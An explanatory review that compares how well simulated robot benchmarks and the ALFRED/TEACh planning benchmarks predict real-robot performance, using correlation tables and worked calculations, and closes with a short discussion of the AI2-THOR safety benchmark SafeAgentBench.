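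*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) used 120 simulated pick-and-place tasks with ten episodes each. For the four policies that also had RoboArena ratings, the Spearman correlation between simulated success and rating was 1.00, but the Pearson correlation was only 0.68. Chance alone would produce a perfect rank match among four policies one time in 24. Two of the four were also nearly tied, with π0 succeeding in 5.0 per cent of episodes and a PaliGemma-based policy in 3.4 per cent.

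PolaRiS had a Pearson correlation of 0.98 with RoboArena, also across four policies, apparently the same ones (π0, π0-FAST, π0.5 and the one based on PaliGemma). Much of the difference between 0.98 and 0.68 may come from the units, since Jain and colleagues used RoboArena's average progress scores, whereas Yang and colleagues used its Elo ratings. An Elo rating comes from head-to-head results and has no fixed relation to a success rate, so two policies that almost never finish a task can have very different ratings if one regularly gets closer.

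| Benchmark | Policies compared | Simulated tasks | Real trials | Agreement with real scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolaRiS, own trials | 5 | 6 | 600 | Average Pearson 0.83 |
| PolaRiS, RoboArena | 4 | 6 | Borrowed | Pearson 0.98 |
| REALM | 3 | 7, under 5 disturbances | Nearly 800 | Strong correlation, p < 0.001 |
| MolmoSpaces-Bench | π family and CAP | Picking | 752, borrowed | Pearson 0.96, Spearman 0.98 |
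| RoboLab | 4 | 120 | Borrowed | Spearman 1.00, Pearson 0.68 |

The five rows are not independent, because all of them use the DROID robot and include members of the π family, and three use the same leaderboard for comparison. Together they are good evidence that several quite different simulators can rank these few policies correctly. It is less clear whether they would correctly rank policies from other developers or on other robots.

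### Benchmarks that predict less well

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of skills, and its simulated scores predict its real ones much less well. It has 42 simulated and 18 real tasks, a common software interface for 30 policies, and a real test site with fixed lighting, layout and reset procedures. The simulated tasks cover generalisation, memory, precision, long sequences and open-ended instructions. In one memory task, the robot sees an object disappear on a conveyor belt and later must pick out a matching one.

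*PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* compared the simulated and real results of the nine models that had both. The rank correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.58 and were lowest where the robot had to align things precisely. With only nine models, even the 0.58 correlation has a 95 per cent interval of about −0.15 to 0.9. The true correlation could therefore be zero or quite high, so the analysis doesn't prove that RoboDojo's simulator fails.

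The simulated and real halves of RoboDojo also don't match each other the way PolaRiS's paired scenes do. At least 24 of the simulated tasks have no real counterpart. All the simulated tasks use the same two-armed robot, while the real tasks use three kinds of robot. Because the halves test different things, a model could do well on one and badly on the other even if the simulator were perfect.

In *X2Real*, the correlation between simulated and real results depended on the choice of tasks. It was 0.96 on general tasks but 0.74 on all tasks together. Similarly, the correlation was 0.79 in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, which uses cluttered scenes, but 0.96 for ordinary picking in MolmoSpaces-Bench.

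These correlations are easier to compare as the chance that simulation puts two randomly chosen policies in the right order. If simulated and real scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$, that chance is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

A rank correlation has to be converted to the corresponding $r$ first, which changes the result only slightly.

| Study | Correlation | Pairs in the right order (%) |
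|---|---|---|
| MolmoSpaces-Bench, picking | 0.96 | 91 |
| X2Real, general tasks | 0.96 | 91 |
| PolaRiS, own trials | 0.83 | 81 |
| MolmoSpaces-CommonSense, clutter | 0.79 | 79 |
| X2Real, all tasks | 0.74 | 77 |
| RoboDojo, highest value | 0.58 | 70 |
| RoboDojo, lowest value | 0.18 | 56 |

If a simulator's results have a correlation of 0.74 with real-robot results, a developer who uses it to choose between two versions of a policy will pick the worse one nearly a quarter of the time, compared with half the time by tossing a coin. The risk is higher if the versions are similar, as successive versions usually are.

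### Precision, contact and soft objects

Simulation never matches reality exactly, but a task that tolerates imprecision hides the difference. In MolmoSpaces-Bench, a pick succeeds as soon as the object rises one centimetre, wherever the gripper holds it, whereas inserting a peg into a hole requires much more precision.

Suppose a policy's placement error in one direction follows a normal distribution around zero, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 5 millimetres on the real robot and 3 millimetres in the simulator. If the task tolerates an error of up to $t$, the success rate is

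$$P(|e| \le t) = \operatorname{erf}\left(\frac{t}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

With a tolerance of 20 millimetres, the policy succeeds almost every time, both in simulation and on the real robot. With a tolerance of 3 millimetres, it succeeds in 68 per cent of simulated attempts and 45 per cent of real ones. The same simulator flaw therefore creates a gap of 23 points on the second task and almost no gap on the first. If the flaw also affects some policies more than others, it can change their ranking on the precise task. This fits the finding that RoboDojo's correlations were lowest where alignment had to be precise.

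Tolerance doesn't explain everything, however. In SIMPLER, the correlation was 0.98 for opening drawers but only 0.77 for closing them, although closing seems the easier task. RT-1-X was the best of the six policies at closing drawers in simulation, with 89 per cent, but only third on the robot, with 74 per cent. RT-1 from the start of training closed 28 per cent of simulated drawers, but the operators stopped its drawer test on the real robot after two trials because they feared damage, and the study counts its real success rate as zero. Perhaps the policy closed some simulated drawers by knocking them shut, which does no damage in a simulator.

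For rigid objects, moderate errors in physical settings do little harm to the ranking of policies. Li and colleagues varied the mass of the can from 10 to 80 grams and the gripper's friction over an eightfold range. The correlation stayed between 0.96 and 0.99 and the MMRV didn't change, although success rates shifted by up to 15 per cent. Jain and colleagues randomly changed friction and mass by up to 20 per cent and the controller's settings by up to 10 per cent. All five policies did worse in the altered simulator, but the correlation was still at least 0.76.

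Li and colleagues got very different results when they disturbed the arm's movements. When they used joint settings that followed the recorded path with about twice the error, the MMRV for picking up the can rose from 3.1 to 7.0 points. Even worse settings raised it to 10.0. Getting the robot's own movements right therefore seems more important than knowing exactly how heavy the can is.

This evidence doesn't extend to towels or a mug full of coffee. SIMPLER covers mostly rigid objects, PolaRiS only rigid ones, and Yang and colleagues note that RoboLab leaves out cloth, cables and bags and has few tasks that require careful control of force. Jain and colleagues compared PolaRiS with RoboArena, a leaderboard for real robots, and stressed that RoboArena includes soft objects and complex contact, which current simulators handle badly. The four policies ranked the same on both, but this doesn't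 show that the simulator can represent soft objects, because policies that do better with rigid objects may also do better with soft ones.

### What the policy sees

Jain and colleagues combined real and simulated parts of the test to see whether the images or the movements caused more of the mismatch, and found that the images did. Visual differences that people barely notice, such as a missing shadow between two objects, can make a policy fail.

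Making only part of the image realistic doesn't necessarily help. Li and colleagues tested three policies on drawers with different combinations of their visual corrections. The last column gives the average gap between simulated and real success.

| Photographic background | Drawer colours matched | Robot colours matched | MMRV (points) | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 8.7 | 27.2 |
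| Yes | No | No | 8.7 | 19.8 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 14.2 | 25.3 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 5.0 | 13.6 |

With a realistic background and drawer but the original robot, the ranking was worse than with no corrections. Li and colleagues suspect that policies perform badly when parts of an image don't match. But the table covers only three policies, so one reversed pair can change the MMRV a great deal.

The average correlation on the Google Robot tasks dropped from 0.92 to 0.78 when the evaluation averaged results over widely varied backgrounds, lighting and table surfaces instead of matching the real scene. The drop occurred because some policies coped with unrealistic images much better than others. Results from such a simulator therefore partly reflect how well a policy tolerates unrealistic images.

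REALM needed no such corrections. Sedlacek and colleagues replayed the same movement in simulation and on the real robot and compared which parts of the image π0 gave weight to. The similarity was 0.85 out of a maximum of 1, which they take as a sign that the simulated images were close enough to the real ones.

### Practice in the simulator

Training a policy on some simulated images can help it adapt to them. In the PolaRiS tests, policies without this training had some success in the rebuilt scenes, but their scores were too unreliable to rank them. A few hundred steps of training on simulated demonstrations considerably improved the correlation between simulated and real results, and 1,000 steps gave consistently good results. When Jain and colleagues continued the training to 10,000 steps, the correlation got worse again. *A Practical Recipe* (2026), a comparison of simulators, also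 found that too much fine-tuning in the simulator makes simulated results less predictive of real performance.

The training probably helps at first by making a policy familiar with simulated images, which removes a handicap unrelated to its skill. Later it teaches the policy how to succeed in the simulator. A weak policy can then catch up with a strong one in the simulator without improving on the real robot.

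LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, is the extreme case. Researchers usually train a policy on LIBERO's demonstrations and then test it on the same tasks. Jain and colleagues did this with their five policies, using 50,000 training steps and 4,500 test episodes for each. Nearly all the policies scored between 90 and 95 per cent, although their performance on the real robot ranged from very good to very poor.

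The choice of training demonstrations also matters. When Jain and colleagues added demonstrations from three of the test scenes, demonstrations of other tasks gave slightly better correlations than demonstrations of the test tasks, possibly because the policies quickly memorised the latter. Demonstrations from entirely separate scenes worked about as well, so new test scenes don't need their own training data.

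This may be another reason for the weak results in RoboDojo. RoboDojo supplies simulated training data, including 100 extra recordings with varied lighting, backgrounds and clutter, so a model's simulated score partly depends on how well it learns from simulated examples.

### Which policies, and whose real scores

Most of these studies include some very weak policies, which tend to raise the correlation, as they did for the can in SIMPLER. The five policies in the PolaRiS tests include π0 and an early, unfinished version of it, along with the PaliGemma policy, which came last in RoboLab. GR00T N1.5 did much worse than the other two policies in REALM's simulated benchmark. Such comparisons are a reasonable way to test whether a simulator can be used to identify bad policies, but they are less informative about whether it can be used to choose between two good ones.

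Small details of a test can also change the gap between policies. Kim and colleagues found that π0.5 was 14 points ahead of π0 at picking up objects with some wordings of the instruction. With wordings common in the DROID training data, the lead shrank to one point. Both results are real properties of the policies, but whether a simulator predicts the gap depends on whether the real-robot evaluators used similar wording.

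Real-robot scores borrowed from another study are hard to compare with simulated ones because the objects, tables, camera positions and instructions differ. Sedlacek and colleagues also note that RoboArena's set-ups change frequently. Kim and colleagues filtered the RoboArena data for picking tasks and used its criteria for partial success, while their simulated picks either succeed or fail. When the simulated and real scores disagree, it is unclear whether the cause is the simulator or the differences between the tasks.

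On the other hand, borrowed scores make it harder to tune a simulator to a particular room, as Kadian and colleagues could in their navigation tests. The scores also average over many laboratories, so a high correlation suggests that the simulated ranking holds outside one kitchen. But a buyer who wants to know how a robot will do in a particular kitchen needs something closer to the PolaRiS approach, with a simulated replica of that kitchen and real trials to check it.

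### Rank, level and reaction to disturbances

Most of the evidence so far concerns how policies rank. Predicting their actual success rates is harder. For the can task in SIMPLER, simulated success differed from real success by about 13 percentage points on average, and five of the six policies did worse in simulation than in reality. When Li and colleagues rebuilt the test in a different simulator, Isaac Sim, simulated and real success were again highly correlated (0.97), but the fully trained RT-1 succeeded in 41 per cent of simulated attempts and 85 per cent of real ones.

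Jain and colleagues also report much room for improvement in matching levels of real-robot performance. Some policies adapt to the rebuilt scenes better than others, and the one based on PaliGemma scores much lower in them than on the real robot. REALM comes closest to predicting the level of real performance, but it used one laboratory set-up and scored partial progress, which is a less strict measure than full success.

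Researchers can correct the level with a small number of real trials. Sedlacek and colleagues mention SureSim, a method that combines a few real evaluations with many simulated ones. A simple way to do this for one policy is to run $n$ real episodes and their simulated twins, plus a large number $N$ of further simulated episodes. If $a_i$ is 1 when real episode $i$ succeeds and 0 when it fails, and $b_i$ is the same for its twin, the estimated real success rate is

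$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} b_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (a_i - b_i)$$

The second term removes the simulator's average error. For a policy that succeeds half the time in both settings, the number of real trials saved depends on how often the twins have the same outcome. If they agree in 95 per cent of episodes, 20 real trials give about as much precision as 100 trials without simulation. If they agree in 80 per cent, the researchers need 80 real trials for the same precision. If the outcomes are unrelated, the twins agree half the time and the method needs twice as many real trials as testing without simulation. A high correlation between the average scores of several policies therefore doesn't guarantee a saving.

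Developers also want to know how changes such as a new tablecloth or a moved camera affect a policy. Li and colleagues compared the sizes of these effects in SIMPLER with those measured in an earlier real-world study of two versions of RT-1, one of them trained on artificially altered images. The table gives the average absolute change in success rate, in percentage points.

| Disturbance | Ordinary RT-1, simulated | Ordinary RT-1, real | Trained on altered images, simulated | Trained on altered images, real |
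|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 4.8 | 2.8 | 12.3 | 16.7 |
| Lighting | 5.7 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| More or fewer other objects | 8.0 | 11.1 | 5.9 | 8.3 |
| Table surface | 14.4 | 38.9 | 18.9 | 16.7 |
| Camera position | 47.3 | 45.8 | 39.4 | 37.5 |

In simulation, as on the real robots, camera position was the biggest weakness of both versions and lighting a minor one. But the simulator greatly underestimated how much a new table surface would affect the ordinary version. The results table doesn't show whether each change raised or lowered success. In simulation, for example, a different background raised the ordinary version's success at moving objects.

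Li and colleagues then used simulation to predict how the colour of a robot's arm would affect two policies on a real robot. In simulation, Octo-Base was very sensitive to the colour, with success rates from 0 to 29 per cent, while RT-1-X stayed between 51 and 65 per cent. They wrapped the real arm in gift paper and repeated the test. Octo-Base fell from 29 per cent to zero, as predicted, and RT-1-X fell from 76 to 52 per cent. The drops were similar in absolute terms, at 29 and 24 points, although the simulation had suggested a larger difference between the policies.

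REALM's evidence on disturbances is broader but addresses a slightly different question. Sedlacek and colleagues found that simulated and real scores were strongly correlated under each disturbance taken separately. A simulator can pass this test without predicting the effect of the disturbance. Suppose two policies score 80 and 40 per cent both in simulation and on a real robot, and clutter lowers both real scores by 20 points but has no effect in the simulator. Simulation and reality still agree on the ranking with and without clutter, but the simulator shows none of the loss.

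Many published findings about policies' weaknesses come from simulation alone. Yang and colleagues report that moving the wrist camera in two simple RoboLab tasks lowered π0.5's success to 60 per cent, while moving the external camera left it at 85 per cent. Kim and colleagues found that π0.5 did worse as the arm's starting position moved away from the one in its training data. The camera results agree with each other and are plausible, but neither study repeated these disturbances on a real robot.

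## What an ALFRED or TEACh score says about a real robot

The paired tests so far compared policies that drive a robot's wheels or joints. ALFRED and TEACh agents can't run on a robot without extra software to carry out their commands. Scores on both benchmarks have risen a great deal since 2021, and a few research groups have run their ALFRED-tested planners on physical arms.

### Scores since 2021

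Padmakumar and colleagues produced TEACh's first scores by adapting the Episodic Transformer, a neural network designed for ALFRED that predicts the next action from the text, camera images and past actions. On ALFRED's test tasks, it succeeded 38.24 per cent of the time in rooms familiar from training and 8.57 per cent in new ones. The adapted version was tested on TEACh's Trajectory from Dialogue, in which an agent gets a whole conversation and has to do everything the Follower did. It succeeded in 0.17 per cent of sessions in new rooms. These tasks average about 130 steps, compared with 50 in ALFRED, and the conversations include small talk and references to earlier messages.

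Later agents split the work between a language model and other software. In HELPER-X (Sarch, Somani and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 is given a few examples of similar instructions and writes a short program out of commands such as "go to" and "pick up". Separate software estimates distances, recognises objects and keeps a map. On 612 TEACh sessions in new validation rooms (used to check progress during development), the best version succeeded in 14.5 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent for the Episodic Transformer and 2.9 per cent for FILM. The previous version, HELPER, succeeded in 13.7 per cent, only about five sessions fewer.

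ALFRED scores are much higher. The table gives success rates in new test rooms, from comparisons in *FlowPlan* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025), *RePlan-Bot* (Gong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) and *AtomTree* (Zhai, Sha and Li, 2026). All agents receive the one-sentence goal, and some also get the step-by-step instructions.

| Agent | Goal only (%) | Goal and steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-Planner | 13.41 | 16.42 |
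| FILM | 24.46 | 26.49 or 27.80 |
| FLARE | 32.57 | 40.88 |
| FlowPlan | not given | 35.64 |
| AtomTree | 41.20 | not given |
| Prompter | 41.53 | 45.32 |
| CAPEAM | 43.69 (rerun: 40.42) | 46.11 (rerun: 43.17) |
| RePlan-Bot | 44.79 | 47.61 |
| EPO | not given | 62.35 |

EPO, a system of language models trained on ALFRED's data, succeeded almost as often in new rooms as in familiar ones (64.79 per cent). The earlier Episodic Transformer succeeded less than a quarter as often in new rooms as in familiar ones. Agents have therefore become much better at handling unfamiliar kitchens, provided those kitchens are in the AI2-THOR simulator.

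Small differences between scores in the table mean little. Gong and colleagues describe RePlan-Bot's results as the state of the art, but their comparison leaves out EPO. When they reran CAPEAM, the agent they built on, it scored about three points below its published results. The two published figures for FILM differ by more than a point. Lin and colleagues list HELPER-X at 35.4 per cent in new test rooms, but Sarch and colleagues measured that figure in validation rooms. That matters because Prompter scored 53.3 per cent in new validation rooms but 45.32 in new test rooms.

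Even the wording of a prompt can change a score. TEACh and ALFRED use the same rooms and commands, but when Sarch and colleagues gave HELPER examples from TEACh and tested it on ALFRED, its success rate fell from 34.4 to 27.5 per cent. An agent that loses a fifth of its successes between two benchmarks in the same simulator may lose more on a real robot.

### Higher scores on easier versions

Several newer tests use ALFRED's tasks but change what the agent has to do. *RoboAgent* (2026) notes that ALFWorld and EB-ALFRED both derive from ALFRED but have different actions and instruction styles. *AgentSpec* (2026) uses only seven ALFRED tasks and gives the agent a list of the visible objects within 1.5 metres. With one attempt at each task, five successes out of seven would give a score of 71 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 29 to 96 per cent.

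ALFWorld shows how much such changes matter. In its text version, an agent reads a description of its surroundings and chooses from a list of permitted actions. Trained language models solve about 90 per cent of the games. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) solved all 134 games set in new rooms with a fixed script that uses no language model. To find a bowl, the script visits cupboards, shelves and tables, starting where bowls turned up most often in the training games. At each stop it checks only whether a bowl is there. When it finds one, it runs a standard sequence such as take, clean and place.

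The list of permitted actions, which a real robot doesn't have, also reveals where objects are, because "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" appears only if the bowl is there. When Chen and Chen blanked out every description, the best trained model still solved 74.6 per cent of the games, down from 91.8 per cent.

Albinhassan and colleagues removed this shortcut in the visual version of ALFWorld. Their agents observed only camera images and whether each action had worked, and completed up to 97.8 per cent of tasks. However, the agents received each goal as a logical formula from the benchmark's records, so the test didn't measure whether they could understand an instruction. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, choosing actions one at a time from the images, completed 50.8 per cent.

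A score above 90 per cent on a test derived from ALFRED is not an improvement on EPO's 62.35 per cent on ALFRED itself, because the ALFRED agents had to interpret English sentences, move through the room step by step and mark objects in the image.

### Planners that also ran on a robot

*PSALM-V* (Zhu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that works out the rules of its environment. It tries a plan, looks at which action failed, and guesses what condition was missing, for example that the hand must be empty before it can pick something up. In ALFRED, 74 per cent of its plans succeeded, compared with 37 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 planning without such rules.

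Zhu and colleagues also tested the planner on a real Franka arm that had to stack coloured blocks. The planner learned every rule correctly in all three tasks, after about nine actions on average. But the arm met only two thirds of the goal conditions overall, because it sometimes mishandled the blocks. It met all of them in a task with four blocks and half of them in each of two tasks with five. Three tasks are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that a robot can fail to finish a task even when its planner has learned every rule correctly.

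Lin and colleagues used the planner FlowPlan both in ALFRED and with a Franka robot. FlowPlan checks its plans against a short list of rules, which they had to change for the robot. An ALFRED agent can open a door while holding an object, but the robot could only put the object down. ALFRED's agent has to turn off an appliance after use, but the robot's cooker switched itself off. Changing the rules took little effort because the list is short.

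*Functional Cache Grafting* (Chun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a comparison of several methods. It covers methods in which a language model controls a robot by writing a program. Code as Policies writes each program from scratch, LRLL looks up earlier programs, RAGCache reuses stored computations to save time, and the paper's own method, FCGraft, assembles programs from functions that have already worked. The table gives success rates on ALFRED tasks of increasing difficulty and on two real tasks for a Franka arm.

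| Method | ALFRED tasks (%) | Tidying a real desk (%) | Preparing a real cooking area (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code as Policies | 46.5 | 33.3 | 51.9 |
| LRLL | 56.3 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| RAGCache | 39.3 | 44.4 | 37.0 |
| FCGraft | 61.6 | 77.8 | 81.5 |

The methods rank in the same order in ALFRED and in the cooking area, and in nearly the same order at the desk. But four methods would fall in the same order by chance one time in 24, and the real-robot success rates appear to come from about 27 trials each. The tasks also have little in common, because the real arm was mounted on a table and never had to search a room. FCGraft was prepared for the real tasks in RLBench, a simulator for robot arms, not in ALFRED. The matching order is better evidence that FCGraft writes good programs than that ALFRED predicts how well a real robot will perform.

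None of these three studies ran matching tasks both in ALFRED or TEACh and on a robot, so they give no estimate of how well either benchmark's scores predict real success. The high correlations for picking up objects in full-physics simulators don't provide one either, because those simulators simulate the grasping that ALFRED and TEACh leave out.

### The case for testing planning separately

Supporters of these benchmarks can argue that a household robot needs to understand requests, find things and do the steps in a sensible order, whatever hand it has. A robot asked to wash a lettuce and put it in the fridge fails if it washes the lettuce twice and never puts it away, even if its grip is perfect.

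ALFRED can measure improvements in planning, as it did in Zhai and colleagues' experiments with AtomTree. AtomTree asks a language model at each point whether to split the current goal into smaller ones or to act. In new validation rooms, a version that only chose the next action succeeded in 14.01 per cent of tasks. Splitting goals raised this to 24.73 per cent, and adding a record of past actions and objects seen raised it to 40.19. Without the record, the agent failed to account for lettuce it had already washed. All versions used the same software for moving and handling objects, so the gains came from planning. A robot whose planner lacked such a record would probably have the same trouble.

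Planning also matters more as tasks get longer. Zhai and colleagues sorted the failures of FLARE, another agent that plans with a language model, by the length of the correct plan. Planning errors caused 38.9 per cent of the failures when the plan had up to seven steps and 68.7 per cent when it had more. Researchers can also score the plan alone, as *Socratic Planner* (2024) does by reporting how often an agent predicts the right subgoals. Faults in the software that carries out the subgoals don't affect this score.

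The argument also assumes that somebody can supply reliable skills separately. SayCan, a system that Ahn, Brohan and colleagues at Google presented in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), was an early test of this on a real robot. Its robot had a fixed set of trained skills, such as finding a sponge or picking up a can. To choose the next one, SayCan multiplied two estimates:

$$\text{score}(k) = P(k \text{ is useful for the request}) \times P(k \text{ succeeds from here})$$

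A language model supplied the first probability for each skill $k$. The second came from value functions, networks that had learned how likely each skill was to work in the robot's current situation.

Human raters judged separately whether the plan was right and whether the robot completed the request. Over 101 requests in a mock kitchen, the plan was right 84 per cent of the time and the robot succeeded 74 per cent of the time. In a real kitchen, the rates were 81 and 60 per cent. If the robot never succeeded with a wrong plan, it carried out 88 per cent of its right plans in the mock kitchen and 74 per cent in the real one. Planning was barely worse in the real kitchen, but execution was much less reliable. This supports testing the two separately, but it also means that the planning score was a poor guide to how often the robot would succeed in a new kitchen.

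### The case against

Critics can also cite SayCan, because the quality of its plans depended on information about the robot's abilities. When Ahn and colleagues removed the value functions, so that the language model chose skills without knowing what the robot could do from its current position, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell from 84 to 67 per cent.

In ALFRED, every pick-up within range succeeds, so an agent has no reason to prefer a plan with fewer of them. Suppose planner A produces right plans for 80 per cent of tasks, with 14 pick-ups and placements in each, and planner B for 75 per cent, with 8. If a robot succeeds at 95 per cent of these and can't recover from a failure, it completes

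$$0.80 \times 0.95^{14} \approx 39\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.75 \times 0.95^{8} \approx 50\%$$

of the tasks with A and B respectively. A wins in the simulator and B on the robot. ALFRED's penalty for long solutions doesn't solve this, since it counts a turn of the head the same as a grasp. On a robot with hands as reliable as SayCan's in the real kitchen, the difference would matter even more.

The commands also change on a real robot. In Chun and colleagues' experiments, programs for the Franka arm had to set the gripper's force and the distance to pull a drawer, while programs for ALFRED only told the agent to pick up a lettuce or open a fridge. A planner trained only in ALFRED has not been trained to set these values.

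Recovering from a failed grasp is also part of planning, and Chen and Chen tested it in ALFWorld. They made each handling command fail 30 per cent of the time and return the message "Nothing happens". Their script, which never checks whether an action worked, went from solving 100 per cent of games to 33.6 per cent. A version that repeated failed commands solved every game again and took fewer than two extra steps on average.

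The best trained model repeated a failed action in only 13 of 403 cases. It still solved 87.3 per cent of the games because it detected the problem later, when the next action was impossible, and this took 7.4 extra steps per game. A robot that behaved this way would drive to the microwave with an empty hand before detecting that the potato was still on the counter. If its training included failures, the model might learn to check, as Chen and Chen point out, so the result shows a gap in its training and not necessarily a limit on what it can learn. The test also does not cover slips that make things worse, such as dropping and breaking a mug.

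Agents can also learn the simulator's rules instead of skills that a robot needs. RePlan-Bot includes a small network that uses the camera image to replace commands that are likely to fail. If the agent is too far from a knife to pick it up, the network makes it step forward, and if the fridge shelf is out of view, it makes the agent look up. Without this network, RePlan-Bot's score in new test rooms fell from 47.61 to 45.20 per cent. Noticing that something is out of reach is useful to any robot, but the network learned what counts as out of reach from AI2-THOR, where an agent can take a knife from 1.5 metres away. Gong and colleagues name the sim-to-real gap as a limitation of their work, and tried RePlan-Bot outside ALFRED only in a simulated table-top scene.

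A low ALFRED score doesn't prove that a method is useless on a robot. Sarch and colleagues list an adapted version of SayCan at 9.9 per cent in ALFRED's new validation rooms, though the original completed 74 per cent of its requests in Google's mock kitchen. The adaptation, the skills and the tasks all differed, so comparing the two numbers doesn't measure the sim-to-real gap. But a developer who rejected SayCan for its ALFRED score would have missed a system that worked fairly well with the skills and kitchen it was built for.

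Errors such as forgetting a finished step or misunderstanding a request would hurt a real robot's performance too, so ALFRED and TEACh can help researchers find them. The benchmarks are much less useful for choosing between two agents that both make few such errors, because the choice then depends on whose plans suit the robot's hand and how each agent responds to failed grasps. Adding random failures, as Chen and Chen did, would test part of this with little extra effort.

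### Safety benchmarks in AI2-THOR

*SafeAgentBench* (2024), by Yin, Pang and colleagues, uses AI2-THOR to test whether household agents refuse dangerous requests. It contains 750 tasks, of which 450 involve ten kinds of hazard and 300 are safe tasks for comparison. Agents carry out their plans through 17 high-level actions. The most cautious of the nine agents tested refused only 10 per cent of the hazardous tasks with detailed instructions.

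AI2-THOR can represent hazards that show up in its stored values, such as a burner left on, a running tap or a shattered glass, but not what most of them lead to, such as a fire or a flooded floor. Its rooms have no people, so nobody can slip, get burnt or eat spoiled food. *SafeAgentBench* partly gets around this by also having a language model judge the agent's plan, but that judgment depends on what the language model classes as dangerous, not on anything that happened in the room.

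The refusal rate shows whether an agent recognises a danger in the request. It needs the least physics, and researchers could measure much of it with text alone. They also have to measure how often the agent refuses safe tasks, because an agent that refuses everything scores 100 per cent. The refusal rate probably carries over to a robot that uses the same language model and gets the same request. It doesn't cover the many household accidents that start with a harmless request, such as when a robot is asked to bring someone a cup of tea and spills it on them.

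The completion rate for hazardous tasks is harder to interpret, since an agent can fail to complete a dangerous task because it refuses or because it is incompetent. Suppose an agent refuses 10 of 100 hazardous requests, completes 40, and fails at the other 50 because it can't find the right object or uses an invalid command. The completion rate of 40 per cent makes it look safer than it is, because it attempted 90 of the tasks and would complete more of them with a better planner. On a robot, unlike in AI2-THOR, failed attempts can also cause harm.

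AI2-THOR scores also don't measure reaction time. The simulator waits for each command, so an agent that takes a minute to react to an emergency scores the same as one that reacts at once. In one test by Chun and colleagues, a gas hose came loose while the real arm was preparing the cooking area, and the arm needed a new program quickly. In the cooking tests, FCGraft took about 3 seconds on average to write a program and Code as Policies about 13. With gas leaking, the extra 10 seconds are a safety problem that no AI2-THOR score would show.
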